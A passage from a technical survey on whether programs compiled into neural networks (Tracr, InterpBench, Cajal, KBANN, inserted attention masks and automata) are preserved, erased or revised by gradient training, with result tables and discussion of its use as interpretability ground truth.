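| Networks to decompile | Weights that training set | Program tokens predicted correctly | Whole programs predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | None | 73.0% | 0.4% |
| Compressed | W only | 66.4% | 0.3% |
| Natural | All | 60.2% | 0.0% |

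The drop from row to row suggests that a program becomes harder to read from the weights as training determines more of them, even when the layers still compute the same things. This evidence is weak. Baker had only 71,000 natural models, compared with 150,000 compressed ones, and the decompilers overfitted on both sets. Baker also kept only compressed networks that closely matched their originals, and many of the random programs gave the same output for every input, which makes them easy to match. A decompiler that reads untouched compiled weights correctly 0.4% of the time cannot yet be used to test whether a program survived training.

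### Holding a network to a program by intervention

Matching every layer's output leaves a network little freedom in how it encodes a variable. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) used a looser constraint called strict interchange intervention training. It builds on interchange interventions, which copy an internal value from one run into another.

One program computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are a's. On "abb", `is_a` is 1, 0, 0 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3. On "bab", `is_a` is 0, 1, 0. Copying the `is_a` values from "bab" into the run on "abb" changes the output to 0, 1/2, 1/3. Training pushes a new transformer to give the same output on "abb" when the values of its corresponding component are replaced with that component's values on "bab".

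The loss has three parts. In the formula, P is the compiled program, N is the new network, b and s are two inputs, y is the correct output for b, and ℓ measures the difference between two outputs:

loss = w₁ ℓ(P(b; V from s), N(b; V′ from s)) + w₂ ℓ(y, N(b; U from s)) + w₃ ℓ(y, N(b))

The first part of the loss copies a component V of the program and its counterpart V′ in the network. The second, strict part copies a component U of the network that has no counterpart in the program and penalises any resulting error. The third is the ordinary task loss.

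An older version of the method lacks the middle part. Gupta and colleagues show that in networks trained this way, several components outside the intended circuit had large effects on the output. This could happen if, for example, one spare head added a quantity and another subtracted it. The two would cancel out in every ordinary run, and training with the older loss would never intervene on either of them.

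The collection holds 86 networks, of which 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a circuit that other researchers had proposed for a language task in GPT-2. Gupta and colleagues evaluated the method on 16 of the Tracr-based networks, which they trained with Adam until every intervention on held-out inputs gave the right result. The trained weights look like those of an ordinary network. For one program, their distribution diverged from that of an ordinary network's weights by 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the compiled weights.

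They then checked whether the components outside each circuit really were idle:

| Intervention on components outside the circuit | Result across the 16 networks |
|---|---|
| Copy one component from another input | Changed at most 9% of outputs |
| Set one component to its average value | Changed at most 9% of outputs |
| Set one component to zero | Changed up to 100% of outputs |
| Set all of them to their averages at once | Accuracy from 0% to 100%, depending on the program |

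The last two rows are less reassuring than the first two. Setting a component to zero is a crude test, because the rest of the network may rely on a constant that the component supplies. The result for removing all the spare components together is stronger evidence. The network that fell to 0% computes the fraction of x's so far. Gupta and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it moved by 0.05 or more, and they note that 84% of answers stayed within 0.25, but an error of 0.25 is large when the right answers lie between 0 and 1.

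*Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks*, Evan's follow-up to the project, suggests a possible cause. The strict part of the loss disturbed only one spare component at a time, so the others could act as backups for it. Evan's version disturbs each spare component with a probability of one half, often several at once, and combines the three parts of the loss into a single update. Gupta and colleagues adopted both changes for the 69 networks they added later. One of these, which counts the a's in a string, was correct on all held-out strings, and its output stayed correct in 99.94% of tests that disturbed spare components.

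The programs are less varied than the number of networks suggests. Many of the later programs apply a fixed function to each entry, such as squaring it, which takes one lookup table and doesn't require moving information between positions. Evan also found that some of the earlier tasks do not work as intended and that some are pure memorisation.

In the same follow-up, Evan trained networks to run several programs through one feed-forward layer, hoping that individual neurons would come to serve more than one program. This sharing would be a form of compression, but Evan did not have time to check whether it had happened.

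These networks start from random weights, as Evan's account states, and the compiled model serves only as a teacher. The method could also be applied to a network that starts from compiled weights, as an extra loss that preserves the program while the network learns something new. Because the method matches whole heads and feed-forward layers, it would fix where each step happens but not how the network encodes the result. A variable could therefore change from a one-hot code to a single number without penalty.

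### One variable in two dimensions

Researchers need a criterion for deciding whether free training has compressed a program. The fraction program is a small example. Let u be the dimension that holds `is_a`, and v the dimension that holds the embedding of "a". At every "a", the embedding puts a 1 in v. The feed-forward layer then adds its own output, and the head multiplies the pair (u, v) by two reading weights and averages the result over the string.

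| Outcome | Feed-forward layer adds at an "a" | Head's reading weights | Head's reading at an "a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1, all from the feed-forward layer |
| Compressed | (0, 1) | (0, 1/2) | 1, half from the feed-forward layer and half from the embedding |
| Bypassed | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 1, all from the embedding |
| Replaced | Anything | (0, 0) | 0; the answer comes from elsewhere |

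At the other letters, the head reads 0 in all four cases, so the first three networks give the same answer on every string.

The second row shows compression. The feed-forward layer still marks the a's and the head still averages the marks, but `is_a` no longer has its own dimension, which leaves u free for other uses. In the third row, the head still averages but the marking step is gone, so training has replaced part of the program with a bypass. Free training with weight decay may be more likely to produce the bypass than compression. The squares of the weights in the table add up to 2 for the compiled network, 1.25 for the compressed one and 1 for the bypass.

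Intervening on the feed-forward layer distinguishes these cases. Replacing the layer's output with its output on a string that has a different letter at that position lowers the head's reading from 1 to 0 in the compiled network and to 1/2 in the compressed one, but leaves it at 1 in the bypass. The program implies a fall to 0, so the compressed network would fail a strict pass-or-fail test even though it still contains both steps.

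Another option is to compare whole sets of activations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* tests whether two networks share an algorithm by checking how well a linear map turns the activations of one into those of the other. The paper uses the InterpBench method to train 100 variants of each of six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four of the programs sort the list and two count its entries. Networks for different sorting programs averaged 0.43 with each other and 0.01 with networks for the counting programs, on a scale where 1 means the test cannot tell two sets of networks apart.

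Such a test should still work if a variable has only rotated or moved to a shared direction. It might work less well for the change in the compressed sorting model, because a linear map can turn a one-hot code into a number but cannot turn the number back.

Full replacement, the last row of the table, can be the hardest case to recognise from the stream alone. The feed-forward layer might still write `is_a` to u as compiled, in its original dimension, but no later step would use it because the model would answer from memorised strings.

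## Training that erases or revises the inserted structure

Training can remove a structure built into a network, even one that suits the task, and it can also repair a structure that is wrong. The evidence for both comes from analogous experiments, none of which involved training a compiled transformer. One group inserted an attention pattern into transformers whose other weights were random, and earlier researchers inserted rules into older kinds of networks.

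### Two rules that fit the same data

Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, trained transformers on data that fit two different rules. Their simplest task is the parity of two bits, each written as 1 or −1, so that the right answer is the product x₀x₁. The strings have 15 bits, and the other 13 have no effect on the answer. The training data leave out every string whose first two bits are both −1:

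| x₀ | x₁ | Right answer, x₀x₁ | x₀ + x₁ − 1 | In the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | Yes |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | Yes |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −3 | No |

In the first three rows, at least one of the two bits is 1, so (x₀ − 1)(x₁ − 1) = 0. Multiplying this out gives x₀x₁ = x₀ + x₁ − 1. The sum therefore fits all the training data, but it has the wrong sign in the missing case.

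The degree of such a formula is the largest number of bits multiplied together in any of its terms, so the product has degree 2 and the sum has degree 1. The minimum-degree interpolator (MDI) is the formula of lowest degree that fits every training example. Here the MDI is the sum, because the answers vary, so no constant fits, and the three training cases fix the three unknowns in a + bx₀ + cx₁ at a = −1 and b = c = 1. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues had earlier found that transformers tend to learn such low-degree formulas.

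Jain and colleagues saw the same effect when they retrained their letter counter on purely correlated strings. In both cases, nothing in the training data penalises the shortcut.

### The same attention pattern in two places

Ma and colleagues tried two ways of inserting an attention pattern that allows only the useful interactions, to steer the transformer towards the true rule. For parity, the useful interactions are those between the first two positions.

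One was to choose query and key weights that produce it, which is also where Tracr stores a selector. They found these weights with two procedures, a matrix factorisation called singular value decomposition (SVD) and gradient descent. The other was to add a mask M, a table with one trainable number for each pair of positions, to the attention scores:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + log σ(M))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Ma and colleagues set M to 20 for allowed pairs and −20 for all others. Since log σ(20) is almost 0 and log σ(−20) is almost −20, the mask leaves the allowed scores almost unchanged and subtracts about 20 from the rest.

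All the other weights started at random values. The models had four layers with three heads each and trained for 90 epochs with Adam. The table gives the percentage of unseen cases that they got right, as the mean and standard deviation of five runs:

| Task | No pattern | Query-key weights (SVD) | Query-key weights (gradient descent) | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of two bits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
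| Majority of three bits | 60.1 ± 22.3 | 64.2 ± 20.7 | 70.0 ± 27.4 | 100 |
| Cyclic sum: 15 products of three neighbouring bits | 4.1 ± 5.1 | 59.1 ± 41.2 | 0.2 ± 0.4 | 99.2 |

On cases like those in training, every group of models averaged at least 93%.

On parity, no model without the mask ever got an unseen case right, but these models had not learned the MDI exactly. The MDI is off by 4 on a quarter of all strings, so its mean squared error is 4, while the models without an inserted pattern averaged 1.41. If the test covered all strings equally, those models typically output about −1.4 on unseen cases, where the MDI outputs −3 and the correct answer is 1.

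The spreads on the majority task are probably wide because most runs learned something close to the MDI and a few found the true rule. The task's training data leave out the same strings, and on those the MDI has the right sign exactly half the time. Four runs at 50% and one at 100% would give a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 22.4, almost exactly the first entry in the majority row. Three runs at 50% and two at 100% would match the third entry. The differences between the first three columns may therefore be due to chance.

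The cyclic sum is an exception to the main result. The SVD version averaged 59% on this task, compared with 4% for the models without a pattern, so structure in the query and key weights sometimes helped, although results varied greatly between runs.

The mask also failed to lead the model to the right rule on a fourth task, which asks for the number x₀x₁ − 1.25x₁x₂ + 1.5x₂x₀. The training data include only strings where the three bits multiply to 1. On the other strings, the mask reduced the average squared error from 15.0 to 5.4, while both query-key versions stayed above 14. The mask kept the model away from the shortcut, since the MDI would have an error of 19.25, but a model that always answered 0 would have an error of only 4.8.

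Models with a mask also needed less data to learn arithmetic. After training on 3% of all three-digit multiplication problems, they solved 77.5% of the remaining problems, compared with about 10% for the query-key versions and 6.5% for models without a pattern. No type of problem was systematically missing from the training data, so this result shows faster learning, not a choice between two rules.

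### How far the patterns drifted

Ma and colleagues checked whether the mask's extra parameters alone explained the improvement. Trainable masks that started at random values or at zero scored 0% on the unseen parity cases. A frozen correct mask scored 80 ± 44.7%, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would give, and it matched the trainable mask on the majority task and the cyclic sum. The correct pattern was essential on these tasks, but making it trainable added little.

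The query-key versions failed even though their starting patterns were no worse. Ma and colleagues compared each starting pattern with the intended one using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. In the one run they checked, both methods started at about 0.0007 on three of the four tasks. On the cyclic sum, the query-key version started closer to the intended pattern, at 0.011 compared with 0.024.

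The difference appeared during training. This table gives the divergence of each attention pattern from its own starting point, averaged over five runs:

| Task | Where the pattern was | Epoch 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Query-key (SVD) | 2.88 | 2.74 | 2.74 | 2.77 | 2.76 |
| | Query-key (gradient descent) | 2.83 | 2.67 | 2.69 | 2.72 | 2.69 |
| | Mask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
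| Majority | Query-key (SVD) | 2.99 | 2.75 | 2.91 | 2.91 | 2.87 |
| | Query-key (gradient descent) | 2.92 | 2.69 | 2.68 | 2.69 | 2.69 |
| | Mask | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Cyclic sum | Query-key (SVD) | 1.36 | 2.16 | 2.39 | 2.29 | 2.24 |
| | Query-key (gradient descent) | 4.46 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 2.81 | 2.66 |
| | Mask | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Weighted products | Query-key (SVD) | 2.72 | 2.77 | 2.73 | 2.73 | 2.73 |
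| | Query-key (gradient descent) | 2.83 | 2.73 | 2.68 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| | Mask | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If a position first attended to only one of the 15 positions and later attended equally to all of them, the divergence would be ln 15, or 2.71. Most of the query-key figures are near that value by epoch 10, so probably little of the inserted pattern was left by then. Among the query-key models, the SVD version on the cyclic sum drifted most slowly at first, and it is also where inserting the pattern that way improved accuracy most. This single case only suggests that slower drift and larger accuracy gains are related.

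Placing a pattern in a mask does not reliably protect it if the mask entries start too small. When they started at ±5 instead of ±20, the unseen accuracy on parity was again 0%, and at ±10 it was 59 ± 54%. If only the mask distinguishes the positions, entries of ±5 still give two allowed positions 96% of the attention at the start, so a pattern can look almost right before training and still be too weak to determine which rule the model learns.

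### Why mask entries move less

Ma and colleagues explain the difference with a theorem about gradients. Consider one receiving position with query q, and let k_j, m_j and p_j be the key, mask entry and attention weight for position j. Then

∂p_i/∂q = (p_i/√d)(k_i − Σ p_ℓ k_ℓ)

∂p_i/∂k_j = (1/√d) p_i(δ_ij − p_j) q

∂p_i/∂m_j = p_i(δ_ij − p_j) σ(−m_j)

The second and third lines both contain the softmax derivative, which also makes Tracr's saturated attention hard to train, but their last factors differ. For a key, the last factor is the query vector, which can be any size and may have to be large to produce a strong attention pattern. For a mask entry, it is σ(−m_j), which never exceeds 1 and is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ when m_j is 20.

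An allowed pair is therefore stable because its σ(−m_j) is tiny, even though it gets plenty of attention. An excluded pair has a σ(−m_j) close to 1 but is stable because it gets almost no attention. With two allowed positions out of 15, a small increase in any one mask entry changes the attention on an allowed position by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ times the increase. If the mask starts at ±5, the factor is about 0.0016, roughly three million times larger, which is consistent with the failure of the weaker masks.

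Ma and colleagues caution that the theorem describes local sensitivity and does not imply that the optimiser always makes smaller updates to a mask. This matters because Adam evens out much of the difference in gradient size. At epoch 10 on parity, they measured a gradient norm of about 8 × 10⁻⁶ for the mask and 0.09 for the query and key weights, but they note that these norms cover different kinds and numbers of parameters and are not directly comparable.

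A second possible reason applies even if Adam moves every parameter by the same amount. Changing a mask entry by 0.001 changes one score by at most 0.001. But if a query and a key each have 64 entries equal to 1.58, their score is about 20, and adding 0.001 to every entry of the query changes it by about 0.013. The query is itself the product of a weight matrix and the residual stream, so small changes to many weights can add up there too.

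Query and key matrices also affect the scores for every pair of positions, and those scores depend on a residual stream whose contents change as the embeddings train. A mask entry affects only one pair and does not depend on the stream.

### From an attention pattern to a whole program

The experiment inserted only an attention pattern, not a program. The embeddings, value matrices and feed-forward layers were random, so no later computation used the pattern correctly when training began. The loss was high, and gradients changed the query and key weights while the rest of the network was still learning.

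A compiled parity program would give the right answers from the start, so with an exact numerical output and squared error, no gradient would push it towards the MDI. Other training settings could still move it, but the early collapse of the query-key patterns does not reliably predict how fast. Jain and colleagues' compiled counter kept its attention to the a's at small learning rates, even though Tracr had stored that pattern in query and key weights. They also used a simpler optimiser, so comparing the two results does not isolate the effect of compiling the rest of the network.

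The location of the pattern is easier to carry over. To preserve a compiled selector during training, one could move it from the query and key weights into a strong mask, but this works only if the selector depends on position alone. A fixed table can therefore represent the fraction program's `prevs`, but not the count program's `picks_a`, which selects different positions in different strings.

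Structure in query and key weights can also survive when it resembles what training would have produced. In *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, Trockman and Kolter (2023) noticed that the query and key matrices of trained image transformers often multiply to something close to the identity matrix, which favours attention between similar or nearby positions. They initialised new models with this structure and a corresponding one for the value and output matrices. In a 12-layer model, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, from 86.1% to 90.8%. After training, the attention maps of the early layers resembled those of a model pretrained on a much larger image collection, while those of the later layers looked more like those of a model trained on CIFAR-10 from an ordinary start.

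That comparison relies on looking at average attention maps, so it is weaker evidence than the measured divergences, but it does suggest that query-key structure can survive training. Trockman and Kolter copied their structure from trained networks, whereas Ma and colleagues inserted patterns that did not help the model fit its training data.

Resistance to training is a drawback if the inserted structure is only roughly right. Ma and colleagues also tested image classifiers with a mask that favours neighbouring parts of the image. On CIFAR-100, the model scored 77.3% without a mask, 79.8% with a frozen one and 82.1% with a trainable one. Training opened additional positions in the mask but kept its core pattern.

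### Repairing rules about DNA

Researchers in the 1990s often inserted rules they knew to be incomplete or wrong and wanted training to correct them. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, did this with KBANN, which turns logical rules into a feed-forward network. Each condition and conclusion gets its own unit. Links with large weights represent a rule's conditions, and links with small weights connect units that the rules do not relate, so that training can add missing conditions.

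One task was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA where a gene's activity starts. The rules came from the biological literature and required a particular sequence near position −35 (35 letters before the gene's starting point), another near position −10, and a "conformation" that lines up the two sites. These rules were so strict that they rejected all 53 promoters in the data along with all 53 other sequences, so they were right half the time.

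Training changed the three parts differently:

| Inserted rules | What Towell and Shavlik read from the trained network |
|---|---|
| Conformation | No longer used |
| Sequence near −35 | Kept, but mostly looser; one of the four rules came out with the same letters |
| Sequence near −10 | Kept, but looser, with some letters now counting against a match |

For example, one inserted rule for the −35 site required all six letters of CTTGAC. One of the extracted rules dropped the first T and accepted any three of the remaining five letters. A program that revised the rules directly, without a neural network, also dropped the conformation rules. This makes it more likely that the network lost them because the data did not support them, rather than by accident.

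### Reading the rules back out

To recover rules from the trained network, Towell and Shavlik looked for groups of links with similar weights. They replaced each weight with its group's average, deleted groups that made no difference, and retrained only the units' thresholds. They then wrote what remained as rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions".

In one of their examples, a unit has three incoming links with weight 6.1 and four with weight 1.1. Suppose its threshold is 11. Any two strong links activate it, since they add up to 12.2, but one strong link and all four weak ones add up to only 10.5. The weak links therefore never change the outcome, and the unit's rule is "at least two of the three strong links".

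For promoters, the extracted rules gave the same answer as the network on 99% of the training examples, and their accuracy on new examples did not differ significantly from the network's. But when the network was wrong, the rules matched its answer only 10% of the time, so a researcher could not use them to predict where it fails.

The method also assumes that training does not change what each unit means. Towell and Shavlik found that these meanings were usually quite stable in the networks they examined, but they cite earlier work suggesting that this may not hold in general. The assumption is a serious limitation for studying mechanism drift, because if a unit came to represent something else, the method would still attach the old name to its new rule. Someone who used the compiler's labels to interpret a trained Tracr model could make the same mistake.

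### Wrong rules that training could not repair

Towell and Shavlik also deliberately corrupted correct rules, using two artificial problems about figures with six properties, such as head shape and jacket colour. The first problem has four short rules, one of which accepts any figure with a red jacket. They tried five kinds of corruption, including deleting conditions, adding unnecessary ones and reversing some. The networks learned the right classification in every case. The extracted rules matched the originals in four cases and included several useless conditions in the fifth.

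The second problem accepts a figure if exactly two of six statements about it are true. Of 15 corrupted versions of this rule, seven produced networks that could not learn their training data. Replacing one required condition with an unnecessary one was enough to cause this. A standard network with random initial weights reliably learned the same problem from 47% of the examples, so starting from any of those seven rules was worse than starting without a rule.

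Towell and Shavlik found that networks with bad rules got stuck in local minima, where every small change to the weights made the loss worse. They had expected these networks to behave like ones that started from scratch. The units' activation function may have contributed, because it flattens out near 0 and 1, and a unit at 0.99 passes on only about 4% as much gradient as one at 0.5. Saturated attention in a compiled selector creates a similar problem.

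These results make it risky to assume that training will fix a nearly correct program. The corruptions in the second problem changed a rule only slightly, but gradient descent did not easily undo them.

### Revising the transitions of an automaton

Recurrent networks allow a more exact comparison between inserted and final rules. A finite automaton reads one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states, following rules such as "in state 2, on reading b, go to state 5". In a second-order recurrent network, each weight connects a pair of current state and input symbol to a next state, so each rule translates directly into a few weights. Omlin and Giles (1992) found in *Training Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hints* that inserting even weak versions of these rules seemed to make training about ten times faster.

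In *Rule revision with recurrent neural networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) then tested whether training could also correct inserted rules. They generated a random grammar, inserted rules into a network and trained it on the grammar's strings. They extracted an automaton from the trained network and compared its transitions with the inserted ones. Training had preserved the correct rules and corrected those that did not belong to the grammar.

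This tests revision better than accuracy does, because it covers each rule separately. However, it shows preservation only in the automaton, where a transition could survive even if training had moved it to different weights. The grammar was also known and its rules were clearly right or wrong, whereas the promoter rules were partly right.

### Regular expressions that learn from examples

Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Cold-Start and Interpretability*, applied the same idea to text classification. They started from regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. One of theirs recognises questions about distance by looking for "how far", "how long" or "distance" anywhere in a sentence. Each regular expression has an equivalent automaton, and Jiang and colleagues turned the automaton into a recurrent network with the update

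h_t = h_{t−1} · T[x_t]

Here h_t counts the ways of reaching each state after t words, and T[x_t] is a matrix with a 1 wherever the word x_t allows a move from one state to another. A simple automaton for "how far" has three states: nothing found yet, "how" found, and match. The counts start at (1, 0, 0), become (1, 1, 0) after "how", and become (1, 0, 1) after "far". The 1 in the last place records the match, and later words leave it there.

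A full table of these matrices would be very large, so Jiang and colleagues approximated it with three smaller matrices. They also mixed in standard word embeddings, which let the network treat similar words similarly. Before training, the network's accuracy was therefore close to that of the original expressions but not identical. The table gives percentages for three datasets:

| | Airline queries | Question types | Spam messages |
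|---|---|---|---|
| Original expressions | 87.0 | 64.4 | 93.2 |
| Network before training | 86.5 | 62.0 | 93.0 |
| After training on 1% of the data | 90.4 | 67.8 | 93.1 |
| After training on all the data | 96.5 | 91.3 | 98.8 |
| Same network from random weights, all the data | 92.2 | 80.6 | 95.4 |
| Expressions read back from the trained network | 87.5 | 73.6 | 92.0 |

The inserted rules still helped after training on all the data, since networks that started from random weights did worse on every dataset. However, Jiang and colleagues normally froze the matrix that links each word to the rules, because training it did not improve average accuracy. The network could still revise how it used words through the embeddings, and the state-transition matrices were trainable.

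To read the expressions back, they multiplied the trained matrices together to rebuild the full table and rounded each entry to 0 or 1. Some revisions are easy to understand. The expression for questions about aircraft gained words such as "jet" and "737". In some places where the original accepted any word, the revised one accepted only about 800 words.

The readable expressions recovered from the trained network contain only a small part of what training added. On question types, the network improved on the original expressions by 26.9 percentage points, but the recovered expressions improved by only 9.2. On airline queries, the gains were 9.5 points and less than half a point, and on spam the recovered expressions were worse than the originals. Most of the improvement depended on intermediate values that the rounding removed, so anyone who examined only the recovered expressions would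 greatly underestimate how much the computation had changed.

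## Compiling part of a model and training the rest

The inserted rules for DNA and text described whole tasks, even if sometimes badly. For many tasks, people can write down only some of the steps. For example, the rule "if the picture shows a 1, return it unchanged" is easy to state, but there is no known short program for recognising a handwritten 1. One option is to compile the known steps and train a network to supply the rest. Training may then alter the compiled steps, or leave them intact but unused.

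Nearly all the evidence on compiling part of a model and training the rest comes from analogous setups, in which either the compiled steps had no trainable weights or the inserted part came from training instead of a compiler. One experiment on transformers may provide direct evidence, but this is unclear from its published abstract.

### Programs with missing parts

Tracr compiles only closed programs, which define every step from input to output. For example, a program that counts the animals named in a sentence needs a few lines of RASP for the counting, but it must also specify which words in the vocabulary name animals. Without that specification, Tracr cannot compile the counting either.

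Writing complete programs is becoming easier, but the limit remains. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write all of a transformer's weights in code, with no training. On 13 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, the strongest agent's networks got every new example right in all 26 runs. The network for greatest common divisors repeats a block that replaces a pair (A, B) with (|A − B|, min(A, B)), so (12, 18) becomes (6, 12), then (6, 6), (0, 6) and finally (6, 0).

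Language tasks have no such known algorithm. The best sentiment classifier used 1,515 hand-written word patterns and a crude rule for negation. The networks did worse at judging whether two sentences are paraphrases than a baseline that always gives the most common answer.

An open program has unfilled parts that a trained network must supply. Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues (2025), in *Compiling to linear neurons*, introduced Cajal, a small programming language whose compiler accepts open programs. It represents true as the vector (1, 0) and false as (0, 1). A function from one truth value to another becomes a 2 × 2 matrix, with the result for true in the first column and the result for false in the second. The program `if x then False else True` therefore compiles to the first matrix below, shown acting on an uncertain input:

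```
| 0  1 |     | 0.7 |     | 0.3 |
| 1  0 |  ×  | 0.3 |  =  | 0.7 |
```

To guarantee that such a matrix exists, Cajal requires a program to use each variable exactly once. The program `if x then False else x` breaks this rule. If x is (x₁, x₂), the program's output would contain the square of x₂, and multiplying x by a fixed matrix cannot produce that square. The programmer has to write `if x then False else False` instead.

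### A conditional that gradients can pass through

Suppose a network supplies the condition c in `if c then p else q`. An ordinary programming language would use a hard branch, which returns p if the first entry of c is exactly 1 and q otherwise. It returns q for c = (0.7, 0.3) and still returns q if training moves c to (0.71, 0.29). The gradient for c is therefore zero, so the network never learns when the condition should hold. The flat steps of the letter counter's lookup table cause the same problem.

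Cajal uses a soft conditional instead, which calculates both branches and adds them in proportion to c:

output = c₁ · p + c₂ · q

For a pixel with a value of 0.9 in p and 0.1 in q, c = (0.7, 0.3) gives an output of 0.66. If the correct value is 0.9, the output should rise. Adding 0.01 to c₁ raises it by 0.009, and adding 0.01 to c₂ raises it by only 0.001, so gradient descent mainly increases c₁. The branches also receive gradients, so a single loss on the final output can train all the missing parts together.

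Velez-Ginorio and colleagues prove that compiled programs give the right results on vectors the compiler could have produced, but a trained network can supply other vectors. They note that if it supplies (1.3, 4.7) as the condition, a compiled conditional with branch values p and q outputs 1.3p + 4.7q, which matches neither branch. The conditional behaves like an if-statement only when training makes the condition close to (1, 0) or (0, 1). A network can therefore stop following its program even though the compiled part has not changed.

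### A fixed path that fell out of use

Their first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The network had to return a 1 unchanged and turn every other digit into a 1. The open program for this is

```
if one(image) then image else toOne(image)
```

where training supplies `one` and `toOne`. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues built three parallel paths. A small network with 100 hidden units decides whether the image is a 1. An identity path, with weights fixed throughout training, passes the original image along. A third path, with 300 hidden units, draws a new image. The soft conditional combines the last two.

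They compared this network with an ordinary one that had 400 hidden units, and report 627,200 trainable weights for each. However, the layer sizes they give add up to only 549,000 for the programmed network, so it may have had a slight disadvantage. They trained both networks on 60,000 pairs of images with Adam, using five random seeds for each combination of four learning rates and four batch sizes.

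The ordinary network learned to draw the same 1 for every input, while the programmed network learned to return images of 1s almost unchanged. The programmed network's best runs beat the ordinary network's best at every batch size, but its use of the identity path changed several times during training. In a typical configuration, it overused the path on all inputs for the first 100 steps. After about 150 steps, it did not use the path on any input. Over the rest of the 3,000 steps shown, it slowly began to use it again for images of 1s.

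The relative quality of the two paths probably explains this. The drawing path produces noise at first, so a copy of the input is a better guess. Once the drawing path can produce a 1, its output is nearly right for every image, since about eight in nine inputs should become a 1 and the rest already are. The only remaining error is the difference between one handwritten 1 and another, so using the identity path reduces the error only slightly.

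The weights of the identity path never changed, so comparing weights would have shown perfect preservation throughout, even while the path was idle. A researcher who stopped at step 150 would have wrongly concluded that training had left the program unused.

The known wiring also helped with debugging. One handwritten 1 looked like a 2, and the network redrew it instead of returning it. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues saw from the condition network's output that it had classified the image as something other than a 1. When they overrode that value, the network returned the original image. They then trained with an added penalty for wrong conditions, which fixed the error. In an ordinary network, they would first have had to find where the network represented the condition, if it did at all.

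### Whether the right program matters

A network with a compiled part might learn faster because the program is right, or only because the part has a useful shape. To separate these explanations, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues used a second task. The network sees two digits and has to say whether they match, meaning that both are even or both are odd. Two trained networks each produce a truth value, x and y, and a compiled program compares them. Multiplying the entries of x and y gives four products, which the program combines with these weights:

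| Output | Both true | Only x true | Only y true | Both false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| No match | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The control replaced these eight numbers with random ones that training could change. It did slightly worse than the networks with the correct program, but better than an ordinary network that received both images at once. Part of the benefit therefore came from the general structure, in which the network classifies each image separately and then multiplies the results.

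Even the correct program does not determine what its learned variables mean. If both networks learned to output true for odd digits instead of even ones, the two middle columns would swap and so would the two outer ones. Every answer would stay the same, so a loss on the final answer cannot favour either meaning. Anyone who uses a partly compiled model as a ground truth for interpretability should check what each learned variable means rather than rely on its name in the source code.

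In a sequel, Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling to Recurrent Neurons*, added loops to Cajal. The network had to blur a picture of the digit n exactly n times. A trained network supplies a weight n_k for each possible number of repetitions k, and the compiled loop computes

output = Σ n_k · Bᵏ(image)

where B is a learned blur. If the network is torn between one repetition and two, the output is a mixture of an image blurred once and an image blurred twice.

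Here the random control learned about as well as the correct program. The programmed network first learned to copy the image and then to blur it, while the control never went through a copying stage. The control was also much larger, since a matrix that maps 784 pixels and ten weights to 784 output pixels has about 6.1 million entries. The result therefore shows only that a big enough component of the right shape could learn to replace the program, not that the program was useless. On a harder version, which also required the network to leave even digits unchanged, the programmed network reproduced images more accurately than the control.

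The correct program was also less stable early in training because it can amplify the mistakes of the parts around it. If the learned blur doubles the brightness of an image, nine repetitions multiply it by 512. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues suggest that a compiler could prevent this by limiting the size of the vectors it accepts or by adding normalisation.

### Open programs in transformers

*Compiling to transformers*, a 2026 ICML paper, extends Cajal to transformers. Its main experiment compiles a conditional reverse program into an attention head, and the rest of the transformer learns to use it. The abstract presents this as a way to test interpretability methods against a partial ground truth in a model trained by gradient descent.

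Attention suits the soft conditional because a head already computes a weighted sum. Suppose the program reverses a string of three tokens if some condition holds and copies it otherwise. Reversal and copying are each a fixed attention pattern, and a condition of (0.8, 0.2) mixes them:

```
      | 0  0  1 |         | 1  0  0 |     | 0.2  0    0.8 |
0.8 × | 0  1  0 | + 0.2 × | 0  1  0 |  =  | 0    1    0   |
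      | 1  0  0 |         | 0  0  1 |     | 0.8  0    0.2 |
```

Each row still adds up to one, so the mixture is a valid attention pattern. This example illustrates the principle, and the paper's own construction may differ.

The experiment's value for studying mechanism drift depends on whether training could change the compiled weights. The abstract describes transformers that are "subsequently trained by gradient descent", which fits either design. The experiment would be direct evidence on compiled initialisation if the weights were trainable, but if they were frozen, it would show only that a transformer can learn to use a fixed program. Frozen weights seem more likely, because the identity path in the first Cajal paper was fixed and a partial ground truth is most secure when training cannot change it.

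Two earlier projects divided a transformer between hand-set and learned parts in other ways. In one, Shaw and colleagues ran an ALTA program on many inputs and recorded its variables before and after each feed-forward layer. They trained the feed-forward weights to reproduce those changes and took all the other weights from the compiler. Training these layers therefore required no gradients through the compiled attention. But the method requires the correct intermediate values, which usually means already having the full program.

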